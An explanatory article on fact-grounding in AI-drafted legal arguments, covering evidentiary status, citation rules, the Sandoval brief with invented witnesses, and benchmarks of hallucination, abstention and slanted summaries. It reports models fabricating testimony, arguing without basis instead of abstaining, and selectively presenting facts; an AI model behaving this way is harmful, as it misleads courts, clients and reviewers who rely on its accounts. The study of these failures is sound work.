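# Keeping an AI model's legal arguments tied to the case evidence

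## What it means for a legal argument to rest on the record

A legal argument applies a rule of law to the facts of a dispute to show what a court should decide. Those facts must come from the record, or case file, which consists of the documents, testimony, exhibits and filings that the court may rely on in deciding the case. Lawyers, and some judges, now draft such arguments with large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that write text in reply to an instruction and any documents supplied with it. The drafts usually read well, but they can contain facts that nobody put in evidence, leave out evidence that hurts the argument, or use only the facts that favour one side. Fact tracking means preventing these problems by linking each step of the argument to the facts it relies on, checking that those facts are relevant and sufficient, and rewriting the step where they are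 not.

### From evidence to result

In an invented case, a shopper sues a supermarket for negligence after slipping in the dairy aisle at 10.40 one morning and breaking a wrist. Another customer testifies that she saw a puddle in that aisle at about ten o'clock. The supermarket's cleaning log has no entry between eight and eleven.

Under a simplified rule, the shop must pay if four conditions hold: the floor was dangerous, the shop knew or should have known of the danger in time to act, the shop failed to take reasonable care, and that failure caused the injury. Lawyers call such conditions the elements of the rule.

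The argument starts from the evidence, meaning the items that a party offers to prove a fact. Here that is the customer's testimony and the log. From these the shopper's lawyer infers that the puddle lay on the floor for forty minutes and that nobody mopped it up, though neither fact appears in the testimony or the log. The customer saw a puddle at ten, and concluding that the same puddle was there at 10.40 requires an assumption about how long puddles last. The gap in the log is evidence of a gap in the cleaning only if the staff normally write their rounds down. An assumption of this kind about how the world usually works is called a generalisation, and almost every inference from evidence to fact needs one. The Ninth Circuit's *Manual of Model Civil Jury Instructions*, which a federal appeals court in the western United States publishes for trial judges, includes a simple example. A person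 who wakes to a wet sidewalk may conclude that it rained overnight, but a garden hose left running would explain the water just as well.

Next the lawyer moves from the facts to the elements. Deciding whether forty minutes is long enough that the shop should have known is a judgement about both the law and the floor. Finally, the lawyer moves from the elements to the result. The shop pays if all four elements hold, and otherwise the claim fails. Each of these inferences, from stated facts or earlier conclusions to a new conclusion, is a step, and fact tracking checks an argument one step at a time.

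The Ninth Circuit manual tells jurors to work in the same order, first finding the facts from all the evidence and then applying the law to them. However, Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that the rule determines which evidence matters, while evidence that emerges at trial can change which rule applies. (If the shopper turned out to be an employee on a break, a different body of law might govern the fall.) They also note that IRAC, a common template for legal writing (issue, rule, application, conclusion), has no letter for facts. A writer or a model can therefore fill in every part of the template without asking where the facts came from.

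### The same sentence with a different status

"The floor was wet" can appear in many places in one case file, and its force depends on the place.

| Where the sentence appears | Its status | What an argument may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit | Allegation: what a party says happened, before proof or admission | Show what the shopper has to prove |
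| The other customer's sworn testimony | Evidence | Offer it as a reason to find that the floor was wet |
| A statement of facts that both sides have agreed | Admitted fact | Take it as true without further proof |
| The judge's written findings | Found fact: one the judge or jury has accepted | Take it as true and build the next step on it |
| A lawyer's closing speech | Argument | Use it to interpret the evidence, never as evidence |

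Testimony establishes facts less firmly than the table may suggest, since jurors may believe all, part or none of what a witness says. A judge may also admit an item for one purpose only. For example, an earlier email complaining of spills in the dairy aisle might be admissible to show that the manager had been warned, but not to show that the floor was wet on the day in question. A program that stores the email simply as "evidence" loses that restriction.

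How much evidence a party needs depends on the stage of the case. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court explained how this applies to the injury a plaintiff must have suffered in order to sue. General allegations of injury may be enough at the outset. At summary judgment, a ruling before trial on the ground that no important fact is in real dispute, the plaintiff must present specific facts by affidavit (a sworn written statement) or other evidence. At trial, the evidence must support those facts if the other side contests them.

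People with legal training get this wrong too. In a 2010 case before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, plaintiffs resisting summary judgment cited paragraphs of their own complaint. They also cited an official memorandum, but in the cited pages an investigator had only summarised what the plaintiffs said in interviews, without making findings. In *Giannullo v. City of New York*, the trial judge accepted that police had received complaints of drug activity in an area, relying on the defendants' memorandum of law, which, the appeals court wrote, "is not evidence at all". The complaint and the memorandum of law were both in the court file, but a search of the file for matching words would not have revealed that they were not evidence.

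Whether evidence establishes a fact also depends on the burden and standard of proof. The burden determines which party loses the point if the matter stays in doubt, and the standard determines how convinced the judge or jury must be. In most civil disputes the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which the Ninth Circuit manual explains as "more probably true than not true". Some civil claims need clear and convincing evidence, enough for a firm belief that the fact is highly probable, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the jurors cannot decide whether the puddle was there at ten, the shopper, who has the burden, loses that point. In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann compared the law to a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." Once the jury finds that the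 puddle was there at ten, it is treated as true in later steps, even if the jurors thought it only somewhat more likely than not.

### The duty to cite the page

American courts require lawyers to show where each fact comes from. Under *Rule 56* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs summary judgment in federal courts, a party who asserts that a fact is or is not in genuine dispute must generally support the assertion by "citing to particular parts of materials in the record", such as depositions, documents, affidavits or admissions. The other party may respond that the cited materials do not establish the fact. The District of Oregon's *LR 56-1 Motion for Summary Judgment* also calls for citations "by page and line as appropriate", and the D.C. Courts' *Civil Rule 56. Summary Judgment* requires the party seeking judgment to put each material fact in its own numbered paragraph.

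Courts expect parties to cite the record partly because searching it takes so much work. A litigation file can run to thousands of pages, and under Rule 56 the court "need consider only the cited materials", though it may look further. Maine courts' *Rule 56* (2011) more explicitly allowed the court to disregard any statement of fact without a specific citation and relieved it of any duty to search the rest of the file. A party who doesn't cite a helpful document may therefore lose the benefit of it. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, told one litigant this when she argued that the trial judge should have considered material elsewhere in the record that she had not cited.

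A party does not automatically lose a case by making an unsupported statement. The judge may let the party supply the support, which the rule's drafting committee expected to be the preferred first response in many circumstances. The judge may instead treat a fact as undisputed because the opponent failed to answer it properly, but only for that motion. If the motion fails, the opponent may contest the fact again, so a list of "established" facts can go out of date within the same case. Missing support matters most when it concerns an element. The committee's notes quote the Supreme Court's decision in *Celotex*, under which a party loses at summary judgment if it has had enough time to gather evidence and still cannot make a sufficient showing on an essential element that it has the burden of proving.

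### How a language model writes the argument

To get a draft, a user gives the model a prompt ("argue that the shop should have known about the puddle") and documents from the case. Software joins these into one text and splits it into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, the software adds one of the likely ones to the end of the text, and the process repeats. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces this left-to-right method to the first of OpenAI's GPT models. Newer systems often write pages of reasoning before the answer, but they generate that reasoning in the same way.

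The supplied documents change the probabilities of the model's next words, often strongly, so a model with the customer's testimony in its prompt will usually write about a puddle at ten o'clock. Its training texts also affect those probabilities. Judgments about falls in shops often mention that there was no warning sign, so the draft may state that no sign stood in the dairy aisle, although no witness in this case was asked about signs. The model produces the true sentence and the invented one by the same computation, which does not check a finished sentence against the file. It generates the page reference at the end of the sentence in the same way.

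Long files are harder to work with, and a common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program picks out passages that seem relevant and places them in the prompt. Linna and Linna say the method significantly reduces invented content but does not eliminate it, and they warn that the usual search looks for similar meaning rather than legal significance. If the search misses the cleaning log, the model writes without it, and a reader can't tell from the prose that it was left out.

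Good prose is thus weak evidence that an argument is grounded in the record. *404 Justice Not Found* (Paar, 2026) starts from a model's resemblance to a judge ("It summarizes the evidence like a judge") and then asks whether anyone should rely on it. Rereading the whole file would show whether any one draft is grounded, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that checking some model outputs takes a person as much work as producing them from scratch. A low average error rate doesn't show that a particular draft is grounded either. The same paper contrasts a 5% miss rate in document review, which a court may tolerate, with a single fabricated citation in a filed brief, which is a different kind of failure.

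### Support, sufficiency and influence

Suppose the model writes, "Staff left the puddle in the aisle for forty minutes," and cites page 12 of the customer's testimony. Three separate things can be wrong with this claim and its citation.

A cited passage supports a statement if, read fairly, it states or implies what the statement says. On page 12, the customer describes a puddle at about ten o'clock. She does not mention the staff, and the time of the fall comes from another document. The page therefore supports only part of the statement, and the rest needs other evidence and a generalisation about puddles.

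Even after the lawyer has corrected the sentence so that every word matches the record, it may not be enough to prove the legal element. The court may hold that a shop has an hour to find a spill, or the jurors may not trust the customer's memory of the time. An accurately quoted fact may also be irrelevant. The colour of the tiles, for example, would prove nothing about what the shop should have known.

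To check whether those facts affected the model's conclusion, one can remove the testimony from the file and ask again. If the model still concludes just as firmly that the shop should have known, the testimony probably didn't produce the conclusion, even if the model cited it. A lawyer might object that courts judge the written reasons, and that nobody can inspect what really moved a human judge either. This objection is fair for an advocate's brief, because the opponent will attack the written reasons and they will be judged on their own merits. It is much less convincing when someone relies on the model's assessment itself, for example to decide whether to settle or as a draft ruling, because an assessment that stays the same when the evidence changes carries no information about this particular case.

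### What a judge would require

Linna and Linna, of Tampere University and the University of Helsinki, consider the question from the position of an impartial judge. Their theoretical paper sets out a reasoned list of requirements. They did not test a system or survey judges, and they give no evidence that any product meets the requirements.

Several of the paper's demands concern facts. A judge must decide a case even when the evidence is unclear, so, it argues, a system must be able to report that a fact remains "unproven" and then apply the burden of proof, instead of quietly assuming an answer. It suggests testing this by deliberately leaving necessary facts out of a case and scoring whether the system refrains from speculation. It would also measure provenance coverage, the share of a system's statements that come with a supporting source, and evidence attribution quality, how accurately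 each claim is tied to its source. Both measures are needed because a model that put a page number after every sentence would have full coverage even if half the numbers were wrong.

Other demands concern the process. The system should log the prompt, the documents retrieved and the intermediate steps, so that the parties and an appeal court can examine them. The court should tell the parties that it used AI, and a human judge must be able to reconsider the question in full. The Council of Europe's draft guidelines on generative AI in courts similarly state that model outputs are never binding and that the traceability of reasoning is one of the vital considerations.

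The weakest part of the list is its technique for recognising an unproven fact. Linna and Linna suggest checking the probabilities the model assigned to its own words and rejecting the answer if they are too low. They concede that the method quickly becomes less effective as answers get longer, that models tend to be overconfident, and that the scores may reflect biases in the training data, such as an over-representation of certain ethnic groups among past cases. A more basic problem is that these scores measure how likely one word is to follow another, while the standard of proof concerns how likely it is that an alleged fact is true, such as that the floor was wet.

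None of their measures directly tests whether the cited facts influenced the conclusion. The system they sketch for small consumer claims comes closer. A language model only extracts the facts, each with its source and a confidence score, and a person reviews any that are contradictory or doubtful. A conventional program then applies written rules to those facts and prints the rules it used, along with the facts each rule relied on. At least for that part of the system, anyone can see which facts produced the result. However, somebody has to write out the rules and all their exceptions by hand, which the paper describes as feasible for claims about defective toasters but "a monumental undertaking" for complex areas of law.

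## How model-written arguments depart from the evidence

A person checking a model's draft against the case file has five kinds of error to look for. In the supermarket case, where the shopper fell at 10.40 and another customer had seen a puddle at about ten, they might look like this:

| Error | What the draft contains | What the file contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "The store manager admitted that the aisle often flooded." | No evidence from any manager |
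| Misattributed fact | "The cleaning log records a puddle at ten o'clock." | The customer's testimony about the puddle, and a log with no entry for that time |
| Overlooked evidence | An argument that the shop should have known of the danger, based only on the customer's testimony | An earlier email warning the manager about spills in the same aisle |
| One-sided selection | A summary of the evidence that mentions the gap in the log | A cleaner's testimony that she mopped the aisle at 10.20 and forgot to write it down |
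| Argument without a basis | An argument that the shop endangered its customers on purpose, built from its opening hours and floor plan | Nothing about anyone's intentions |

Checking each sentence of the draft against its source will expose invented and misattributed facts, but not overlooked evidence, because the draft has no sentence about it. To find overlooked evidence, the checker has to start from the file and look for each important item in the draft. One-sided selection also consists of true sentences, so a checker can recognise it only by comparing what the draft left out with what it kept. In the last row, too, every fact and page reference may be correct, but the model should have reported that the file offers no support for the argument instead of writing it.

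### Invented testimony in a murder appeal

In *State v. Sandoval*, the New Mexico Supreme Court considered a brief that contained invented witnesses and false testimony attributed to real ones. Stephen Aarons, a private lawyer in Santa Fe, represented Oscar Renee Sandoval on appeal, who had been sentenced to life in prison for murdering the mother of his children. According to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters report from September 2026, Aarons used ChatGPT to summarise the trial from a computer-generated transcript and other case materials. He told the justices he had presumed it would produce "a bulletproof summary".

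The brief cited four witnesses who did not exist. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) gives their names from the court's order: Officer Michelle Amarillo, Officer Sanchez, Manal Al-Jibury and Teresa Marquez. According to the order, the brief also attributed false testimony to three people. In the brief, Danny Stanton testified that the defendant had threatened him, Linda Stanton described threats to her husband, and Mariah Chavez described the shooter's clothing and appearance. The brief also misrepresented two of the court's earlier decisions.

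The invented witnesses were easier to catch than the false testimony attributed to real ones. Anyone who searched the transcript for "Amarillo" would have found no such officer. A search for a real witness's name would have succeeded, and a hurried reader might have stopped there. To discover that the testimony was false, someone had to compare the brief with what the witness actually said.

ChatGPT invented testimony even though it had a transcript to work from. The transcript was computer-generated and may have contained errors that contributed, but transcription errors are very unlikely to explain four invented witnesses. The inventions also did not help the side that filed them. The brief defended a man convicted of murder, yet it included invented testimony that he had threatened people, which his lawyer had no reason to add. A checker who looked only for facts that seemed too good to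 be true would have missed some of the worst errors in this brief.

*New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court* (Olaque, 2026) reports that Aarons told the justices, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings." The model had written that summary of the evidence, and the argument relied on it. Someone comparing the brief with the summary could have found that they agreed and still missed the false testimony. A reviewer has to check each fact against the record itself, because an earlier document written by the same model may contain the same invented facts.

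On 9 September 2026 the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the state's disciplinary board. It also appointed a public defender and struck all the briefs in Sandoval's appeal, which had to start again with new ones. Reuters noted that judges had already sanctioned dozens of lawyers for inventing case citations or misquoting the law, and that this filing appeared to go further because it contained fabricated testimony.

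### Measuring the errors on coded cases

Measuring how often models make such errors requires many briefs, and checking real ones is slow because someone has to read the case file behind each one. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using artificial cases made up only of coded facts. A program could then compare the facts in a model's argument with the facts the model had received.

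The codes came from research on trade secret disputes, in which one company accuses another of taking its confidential information. Since the early case-comparison programs HYPO and CATO, researchers have described these disputes with factors, standard types of fact that each favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26 factors in the CATO catalogue, 13 for each side. For example, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement, and it helps the defendant if anyone could have learned the secret by taking the product apart.

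Each test item contained a current dispute and two decided cases, one won by the plaintiff and one by the defendant. The model had to write a three-part exchange, speaking for both sides in turn:

1. The plaintiff cites the case that the plaintiff won and points out the factors it shares with the current dispute.
2. The defendant explains how that case differs and cites the other one as a counterexample.
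3. The plaintiff replies by explaining how the defendant's case differs.

Zhang and colleagues generated 30 of these sets of three cases, or triples, for each of three tests. In the first test, the model had to produce the standard exchange. In the second, they swapped the order of the two precedents, and the model had to work out from the outcomes which one each side should cite. In the third, the current dispute shared no factors with either precedent. If the model found no common factors, the prompt required it to output a set phrase saying so and stop. Each case typically had 11 to 13 factors, so a triple had about 36.

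The researchers ran eight models on the tests in May 2025. Another model, GPT-4.1, listed the factors claimed for each case in each finished argument, and the scores were based on these lists. Spot checks suggested that GPT-4.1 read the arguments accurately, although any misreading would have counted as an error by the model being tested.

The paper defines three scores. In the formulas below, T is the number of factors in the three input cases, counted separately for each case. H is the number of factors the model attributes to a case that lacks them, and U is the number it attributes correctly. For the third test, N is the number of triples that call for abstention, and A is the number on which the model abstained.

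- Hallucination accuracy = (1 − H/T) × 100%
- Factor utilisation recall = (U/T) × 100%
- Abstention ratio = (A/N) × 100%

The first score, H, counts invented and misattributed facts the same way. If the model falsely states that the current dispute involved a bribe, H rises by one whether the model invented the bribe or took it from one of the precedents.

### A small example

The paper includes a sample triple with only nine factors, which is small enough to score by hand:

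| Case | Facts favouring the plaintiff | Facts favouring the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Current dispute | Defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Agreement did not specify what was confidential; plaintiff waived confidentiality |
| First precedent (plaintiff won) | Defendant bribed an employee; defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement | Product could be reverse-engineered |
| Second precedent (defendant won) | Defendant bribed an employee; plaintiff restricted disclosures by outsiders | Agreement did not specify what was confidential |

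Suppose a model writes a short argument about these cases. For the plaintiff, it writes that the current dispute and the first precedent both involved a nondisclosure agreement. For the defendant, it writes that the agreements in the current dispute and the second precedent were both unspecific. In the reply, it adds that the defendant in the current dispute bribed an employee. This is false, because the bribes occurred in the precedents.

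The argument makes four correct claims (U = 4) and one false claim (H = 1), and the model could have used nine facts (T = 9). Hallucination accuracy is 1 − 1/9, or 88.9%, and recall is 4/9, or 44.4%. However, one of the five claims is false, so a reader who trusts the argument will be wrong about 20% of what it asserts, not 11%. The two error rates differ because the formula divides the false claims by the nine available facts rather than the five claims made. The score therefore overstates the reliability of a model that uses few facts.

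The published results show the effect. In the table, the first two scores come from the standard exchange, and the abstention ratio comes from the third test. The last column estimates the share of claimed factors that were false, based on the first two scores.

| Model | Hallucination accuracy | Factor recall | Abstention ratio | False share of claimed factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.64% | 85.22% | 86.67% | 0.4% |
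| Llama-3-70B | 96.36% | 77.51% | 3.33% | 4.5% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 96.45% | 69.47% | 0% | 4.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 96.96% | 53.95% | 50.00% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.95% | 42.47% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.39% | 64.63% | 0% | 10.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.38% | 72.61% | 23.33% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 91.73% | 61.40% | 56.67% | 11.9% |

GPT-4o-mini scored 96.95% on the first score, close to GPT-4o's 99.64%, but it used fewer than half of the available factors. About one in fifteen of the factors it claimed was false, compared with about one in 240 for GPT-4o. The rate was more than one in ten for the two reasoning models at the bottom, which write out their thinking before they answer. A lawyer would not want to file a brief with that many false statements, though Zhang and colleagues call the weaker models' accuracy respectable.

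Swapping the precedents made little difference to hallucination accuracy, which stayed above 90% for every model. It affected recall more, lowering GPT-4o's to 76.61% and raising GPT-4o-mini's to 49.55%.

All these models are old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several generations of stronger models have followed it, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current product would perform for a lawyer. The differences between the columns are more likely to remain useful, because they show that a model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Llama-3-70B, for example, had the second-highest recall but abstained only once in thirty attempts.

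The test also did not measure most of the kinds of error found in *Sandoval*. The models received a clean list of labelled facts, and the scoring checked only for factors from a fixed catalogue. It could catch a factor placed in the wrong case, but not an invented police officer or a false description of someone's clothes. GPT-4o therefore scored 99.64% on a much easier task than summarising a trial transcript.

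### Whether the test exaggerates the omissions

The models' recall scores ranged from 42% to 85%, which suggests that they overlooked a great deal. Part of this may be due to how Zhang and colleagues ran and scored the test.

The length limit may explain some of the missing factors. The researchers limited the output to 500 tokens, or 5,000 for the reasoning models. A label such as "F21 Knew-info-confidential (P)" takes up roughly ten tokens, so naming 36 factors once each could use most of the 500 tokens before any connecting sentences. An argument that ran out of space would lose the end of the plaintiff's reply and the factors in it. However, a model can save space by naming a shared factor once for two cases, and the paper reports that 500 tokens were enough for an exchange of typical length. GPT-4o used 85% of the factors under the same limit as GPT-4o-mini. The reasoning models still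 left out 27% and 39% of the factors with ten times the space, although their written reasoning may have used up much of it. The limit hardly explains why one model used twice as many factors as another. Running the test again with a higher limit would settle the question with little effort.

The scoring formula is a more serious problem, because it gives credit for every factor in every case, whether or not the argument needs it. Take the nine-factor example again, and suppose that a model follows the prescribed pattern perfectly:

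- The plaintiff cites the nondisclosure agreement in both the current dispute and the first precedent.
- The defendant answers that the first precedent also involved a bribe, and that the current dispute has an unspecific agreement and a waiver, which the first precedent did not. The defendant then cites the second precedent for its own unspecific agreement.
- The plaintiff replies that the second precedent involved no nondisclosure agreement.

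This exchange includes every point the pattern requires but uses only six of the nine factors, so a model that follows its instructions exactly gets a recall of 66.7%. The other three factors don't fit the pattern, though a skilled advocate might still use them, for instance by arguing that the plaintiff in the first precedent won *even though* the product could be reverse-engineered.

The formula also gives a model a higher score for listing everything. In one argument the paper quotes, GPT-4o, arguing for the plaintiff, included a waiver of confidentiality among the similarities with the plaintiff's precedent, even though a waiver helps the defendant. Correctly naming the waiver raises recall whether or not it improves the argument, so some of GPT-4o's lead may come from such lists.

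The scores probably overstate how often the models left out something that mattered, but the models did leave out some important facts. In one of the arguments that Zhang and colleagues read by hand, Llama-3-8B failed to mention that a former employee had brought the plaintiff's development materials along. That fact appeared in both the current dispute and the plaintiff's precedent and favoured the plaintiff in both, so it belonged in the first part of the argument. A fairer measure would count only the factors that each part of the exchange calls for and give more weight to those that could change the result.

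Real cases are also harder because a lawyer must first find the relevant facts in pages of prose, whereas the test gave the model each fact with a label showing which side it favoured. Zhang and Ashley's October 2026 paper bears on that earlier step. They gave three small open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, passages of two to four sentences that usually contained a single factor, and trained simple classifiers to tell from the models' internal activity whether a given factor was present. The classifiers were almost perfect for each of the 26 factors. However, a classifier that used only words and word pairs did about as well, so the wording alone was enough to identify the factors. The experiment shows that the information is present inside the models, but it did not test whether they would use it in an argument.

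### Arguing without a basis

The third test used only 30 triples, so the abstention ratios are based on small counts. GPT-4o abstained correctly 26 times, Qwen-QWQ-32B 17 times, Llama-4-Maverick 15 times, DeepSeek's model 7 times and Llama-3-70B once. The other three models never abstained. By a standard calculation of sampling error, GPT-4o's true rate could be between about 70% and 95%. The true rate for each of the three models that never abstained could be as high as about 11%, which would still be very poor.

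The researchers scored strictly, treating any departure from the set phrase as an error, but cases of this kind were rare. Usually the model wrote the three-part argument anyway.

GPT-4o's failures were not always easy to see from the facts it cited. In one, it argued that the defendant's invasive techniques and deception supported the plaintiff. Both facts were in the current dispute and favoured the plaintiff, but neither precedent shared them, so they gave no basis for a comparison. A checker who only looked up each fact would have missed this, because finding the fault also required checking the facts against the precedents.

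In its reasoning, DeepSeek's model correctly wrote that it should stop if the cases had no factors in common, but then wrote that the current dispute and the first precedent shared two (security measures and the defendant's knowledge that the information was confidential). This was false, and a hallucination by the paper's own definition. Zhang and colleagues describe the arguments from failed abstentions as free of misattributed facts, but that is inconsistent with their scores for some models. Llama-3-8B's hallucination accuracy on this test was 84.91%, which works out to about five false claims per triple.

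The structure of the request probably contributes. Most of the prompt describes an argument to write, and the model's training has made it good at continuing in the form it has been shown. A lawyer's prompt often gives even less encouragement to stop. "Argue that the shop knew of the danger" assumes that there is something to argue, and unlike the researchers' prompt it has no instruction for the case where there isn't. (Later work on the same task divided it among several cooperating models, partly to deal with this problem.)

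The test covered only the clearest situation, where the cases had nothing in common. In practice, a file may contain one weak piece of evidence for a point, and lawyers disagree about whether that is enough to argue it. A useful system would also need to decline to argue one element while still arguing the others. A model that can't recognise when a point has no support is unlikely to manage these finer judgements, but passing the test would not show that it can.

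### Selecting facts for one side

Counting omissions doesn't show whether they follow a pattern. A summary that leaves out the three facts most damaging to the defendant is slanted, but it has the same number of omissions as one that leaves out three facts at random. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested whether a model's choice of facts changes with the legal role it is asked to play.

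In the study, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each summarised 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half from criminal law and half from private law. Each model summarised every criminal case four times: as a judge, as a prosecutor, as a defence lawyer and with no assigned role. For private disputes, the plaintiff's and respondent's lawyers replaced the prosecutor and defence lawyer. This produced 1,600 summaries in total. Both models date from 2024, so these results are as old as those on trade secrets.

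To score the summaries, Cho and colleagues used other models in three stages. The first stage extracted the relevant facts from the full judgment. The second labelled each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral, always from the position of the defence in criminal cases and of the plaintiff in private ones. The third checked whether each fact appeared in the summary, even in different words. From this they calculated the fact inclusion rate, which is the share of all extracted facts that the summary includes, and a favourability score:

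Favourability = share of favourable facts included − share of unfavourable facts included

If a summary includes six of eight facts that help the defence (75%) and two of four that hurt it (50%), its favourability score is 0.25. A score of zero means the summary included both kinds at the same rate.

Summaries written for an advocate included fewer of the facts than those written for a judge or with no role, even though o1's defence summaries were about twice as long as its criminal-law summaries with no role (670 words on average, against 337). The extra words evidently went into argument. The prompts help explain the difference. The researchers told the judge model to summarise the facts, but they told the defence model to summarise the arguments for its client and the facts that support them, so it was following an instruction to be selective.

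The favourability scores give much weaker evidence of slant than the paper's conclusions suggest. With GPT-4o as the scoring model, defence summaries had an average score of 0.012 for facts, which means they included favourable facts at a rate 1.2 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones. Judge summaries scored 0.026, and summaries written with no assigned role scored 0.047. On this measure, asking a model to defend the accused made its choice of facts less favourable to the accused than giving it no role. Human-written summaries from Swissblawg, a legal blog used for comparison, scored the same as the defence summaries. A second scoring model, from DeepSeek, gave both the defence and blog summaries 0.041. In private law, the plaintiff's summaries favoured the plaintiff according to one scoring model but not the other. Most of these averages were smaller than their spread across the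 scoring set-ups.

An earlier check in the same study has a similar weakness. A third model rated the bias of o1's summaries from 0 to 10, based on what they left out compared with the blog. The advocates' summaries scored about half a point higher than the judge's, and the difference was statistically clear. But the judge's summaries scored about 6.5, so most of the rating must reflect something other than partisanship, perhaps the ordinary differences between any two summaries of a long judgment.

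Human readers saw a much stronger effect than the inclusion counts show. Three people with Swiss legal training read summaries of ten of the cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, and fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. The difference is large, but the exact percentages mean little with only five criminal cases, and the readers agreed only moderately with one another.

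The most likely explanation is that most of the slant lay in how the summaries presented the facts. The inclusion count treats a damaging fact the same way whether a defence summary states it plainly or explains it away in the next sentence. It also gives decisive and trivial facts equal weight. The legal reasoning scores partly support this explanation. Summaries in every role included more of the court's reasoning against the accused than in their favour, but the imbalance was clearly smaller in the defence summaries (−0.025, compared with −0.093 for the prosecutor, with GPT-4o scoring). A checker who only looks at which facts appear would miss a good deal of one-sidedness.

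The study started from judgments, which also limits what it can show about case files. A judgment contains mainly the facts that the court accepted, and the court has already done much of the sorting and weighing. A model working from the original file would have far more material, including contested testimony, and more opportunity to select evidence that favors one side.

### When one-sidedness misleads

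Selecting facts is part of an advocate's job. Cho and colleagues note that Swiss law expects a defence lawyer to emphasise whatever exonerates the client but obliges a prosecutor to consider both incriminating and exculpatory facts. In the supermarket case, the shopper's lawyer has no duty to present the shop's side. The shop's lawyer will call the cleaner who mopped the aisle at 10.20, and the court will hear both versions.

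Suppose the customer had testified that she saw a puddle at ten and then watched an employee mop it up. A brief that quoted only the first half would give the court a false account of her testimony, although every quoted word would be accurate. An advocate may leave out another witness's contrary evidence, but goes too far by cutting the half of a sentence that reverses its meaning.

Whether a one-sided text misleads also depends on who reads it and why. The shopper's lawyer needs to know about the cleaner before deciding whether to settle, and a summary that omits the cleaner may lead the client to refuse a good offer. A one-sided summary is even less useful to a judge who asked for a neutral one. Both readers may miss the slant, because a model can write a slanted summary in the same even tone as a balanced one.

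Cho and colleagues worry that a model could start to slant its summaries without being told to. After weeks of helping a defence lawyer, it might infer the role from earlier conversations and write its summaries to suit, which they call stakeholder drift bias. They did not test this, and every advocate's summary in their experiment came from an explicit prompt. They also warn that in any system that works in stages, later steps that rely on a model's summary will lack whatever it left out. Errors can carry forward too, as when the false testimony in Aarons's summary ended up in his brief. Cho and colleagues recommend checking for omissions before each handover.

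For a legal argument, that means collecting the evidence on both sides before an advocate, human or model, decides what to use. The lawyer may still leave the cleaner's testimony out of the shopper's brief, but will do so knowingly.

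## Turning the case file into a numbered list of facts

The first task is to make a numbered list of what the case file contains, covering the evidence for both sides. Each step of the argument can then cite entries by number, and a checker can look them up.

### What an entry should hold

An entry should state one fact. "The customer saw a puddle at ten and nobody mopped it up" needs two entries, because the customer's testimony supports only the first half. An entry from the supermarket case might look like this:

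| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 7 | Each step rewords the fact, and its meaning drifts |
| Statement | Another customer saw a puddle in the dairy aisle | Steps cite a whole document instead of a fact |
| Exact words and location | "There was a puddle by the milk", testimony, page 12, lines 4–9 | A checker has to search the file and may settle for a similar passage |
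| Who asserts it | The customer, a witness for the shopper | The draft credits the cleaning log with what a witness said |
| Status | Disputed | An allegation turns into an established fact |
| Time of the event | About 10.00 | A puddle that appeared after the fall passes for one that caused it |
| Date of the document | Eleven months after the fall | Nobody asks how well the witness remembered |
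| Conflicting entries | 12: the cleaner says she mopped the aisle at 10.20 | The draft gives one side only |

Entries 7 and 12 can both be true, but the cleaner's testimony weakens the inference from the customer's testimony that the puddle was still there at 10.40. The last field should therefore include entries that undermine an obvious inference from the fact, as well as entries that deny the fact itself.

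Two Hong Kong cases show why the time of each fact matters. dcc.law's *Case Commentary* describes *So Kai Wing v Sino Estates Management*, in which a man who said he had slipped in the lift lobby of a block of flats lost his case. He admitted that he had noticed no water when he walked past the same spot about three minutes earlier, and none of the nine other people who crossed the lobby in the preceding hours had reported any. Mondaq's *occupiers liability defence upheld in slip fall at cinema* describes a case in which a cinema put a mat outside its toilets after an accident, and the High Court held that this did not prove earlier negligence. An undated entry reading "there was a mat outside the toilets" would suggest that the cinema had taken the precaution before the accident.

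*Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) presents a program that extracts values from litigation files and requires the verbatim text, source document and location for each one. Photographs and recordings need further fields. *OmniaBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes a task about a fall in which the agent must file surveillance screenshots with their source, the dates of collection and filing, and a note that nobody has yet verified their authenticity. The agent must also mark their relevance as "high", but a fact list is better without that label because relevance depends on an argument that nobody has written yet.

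Documents also replace one another, as when a witness corrects a statement, and the entry should record this. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested what happens when such information is missing, using 48 links that showed whether a document was still current. Given the correct link, four models each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. The researchers then deleted half the links. A simple lookup still caught the 24 faults whose links remained, but none of the other 24. The experiment did not involve case facts, but an unrecorded conflict would probably cause the same problem, because a lookup returns the same result whether there is no conflict or somebody forgot to record one.

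### The list for *Chen v. MTR Corporation*

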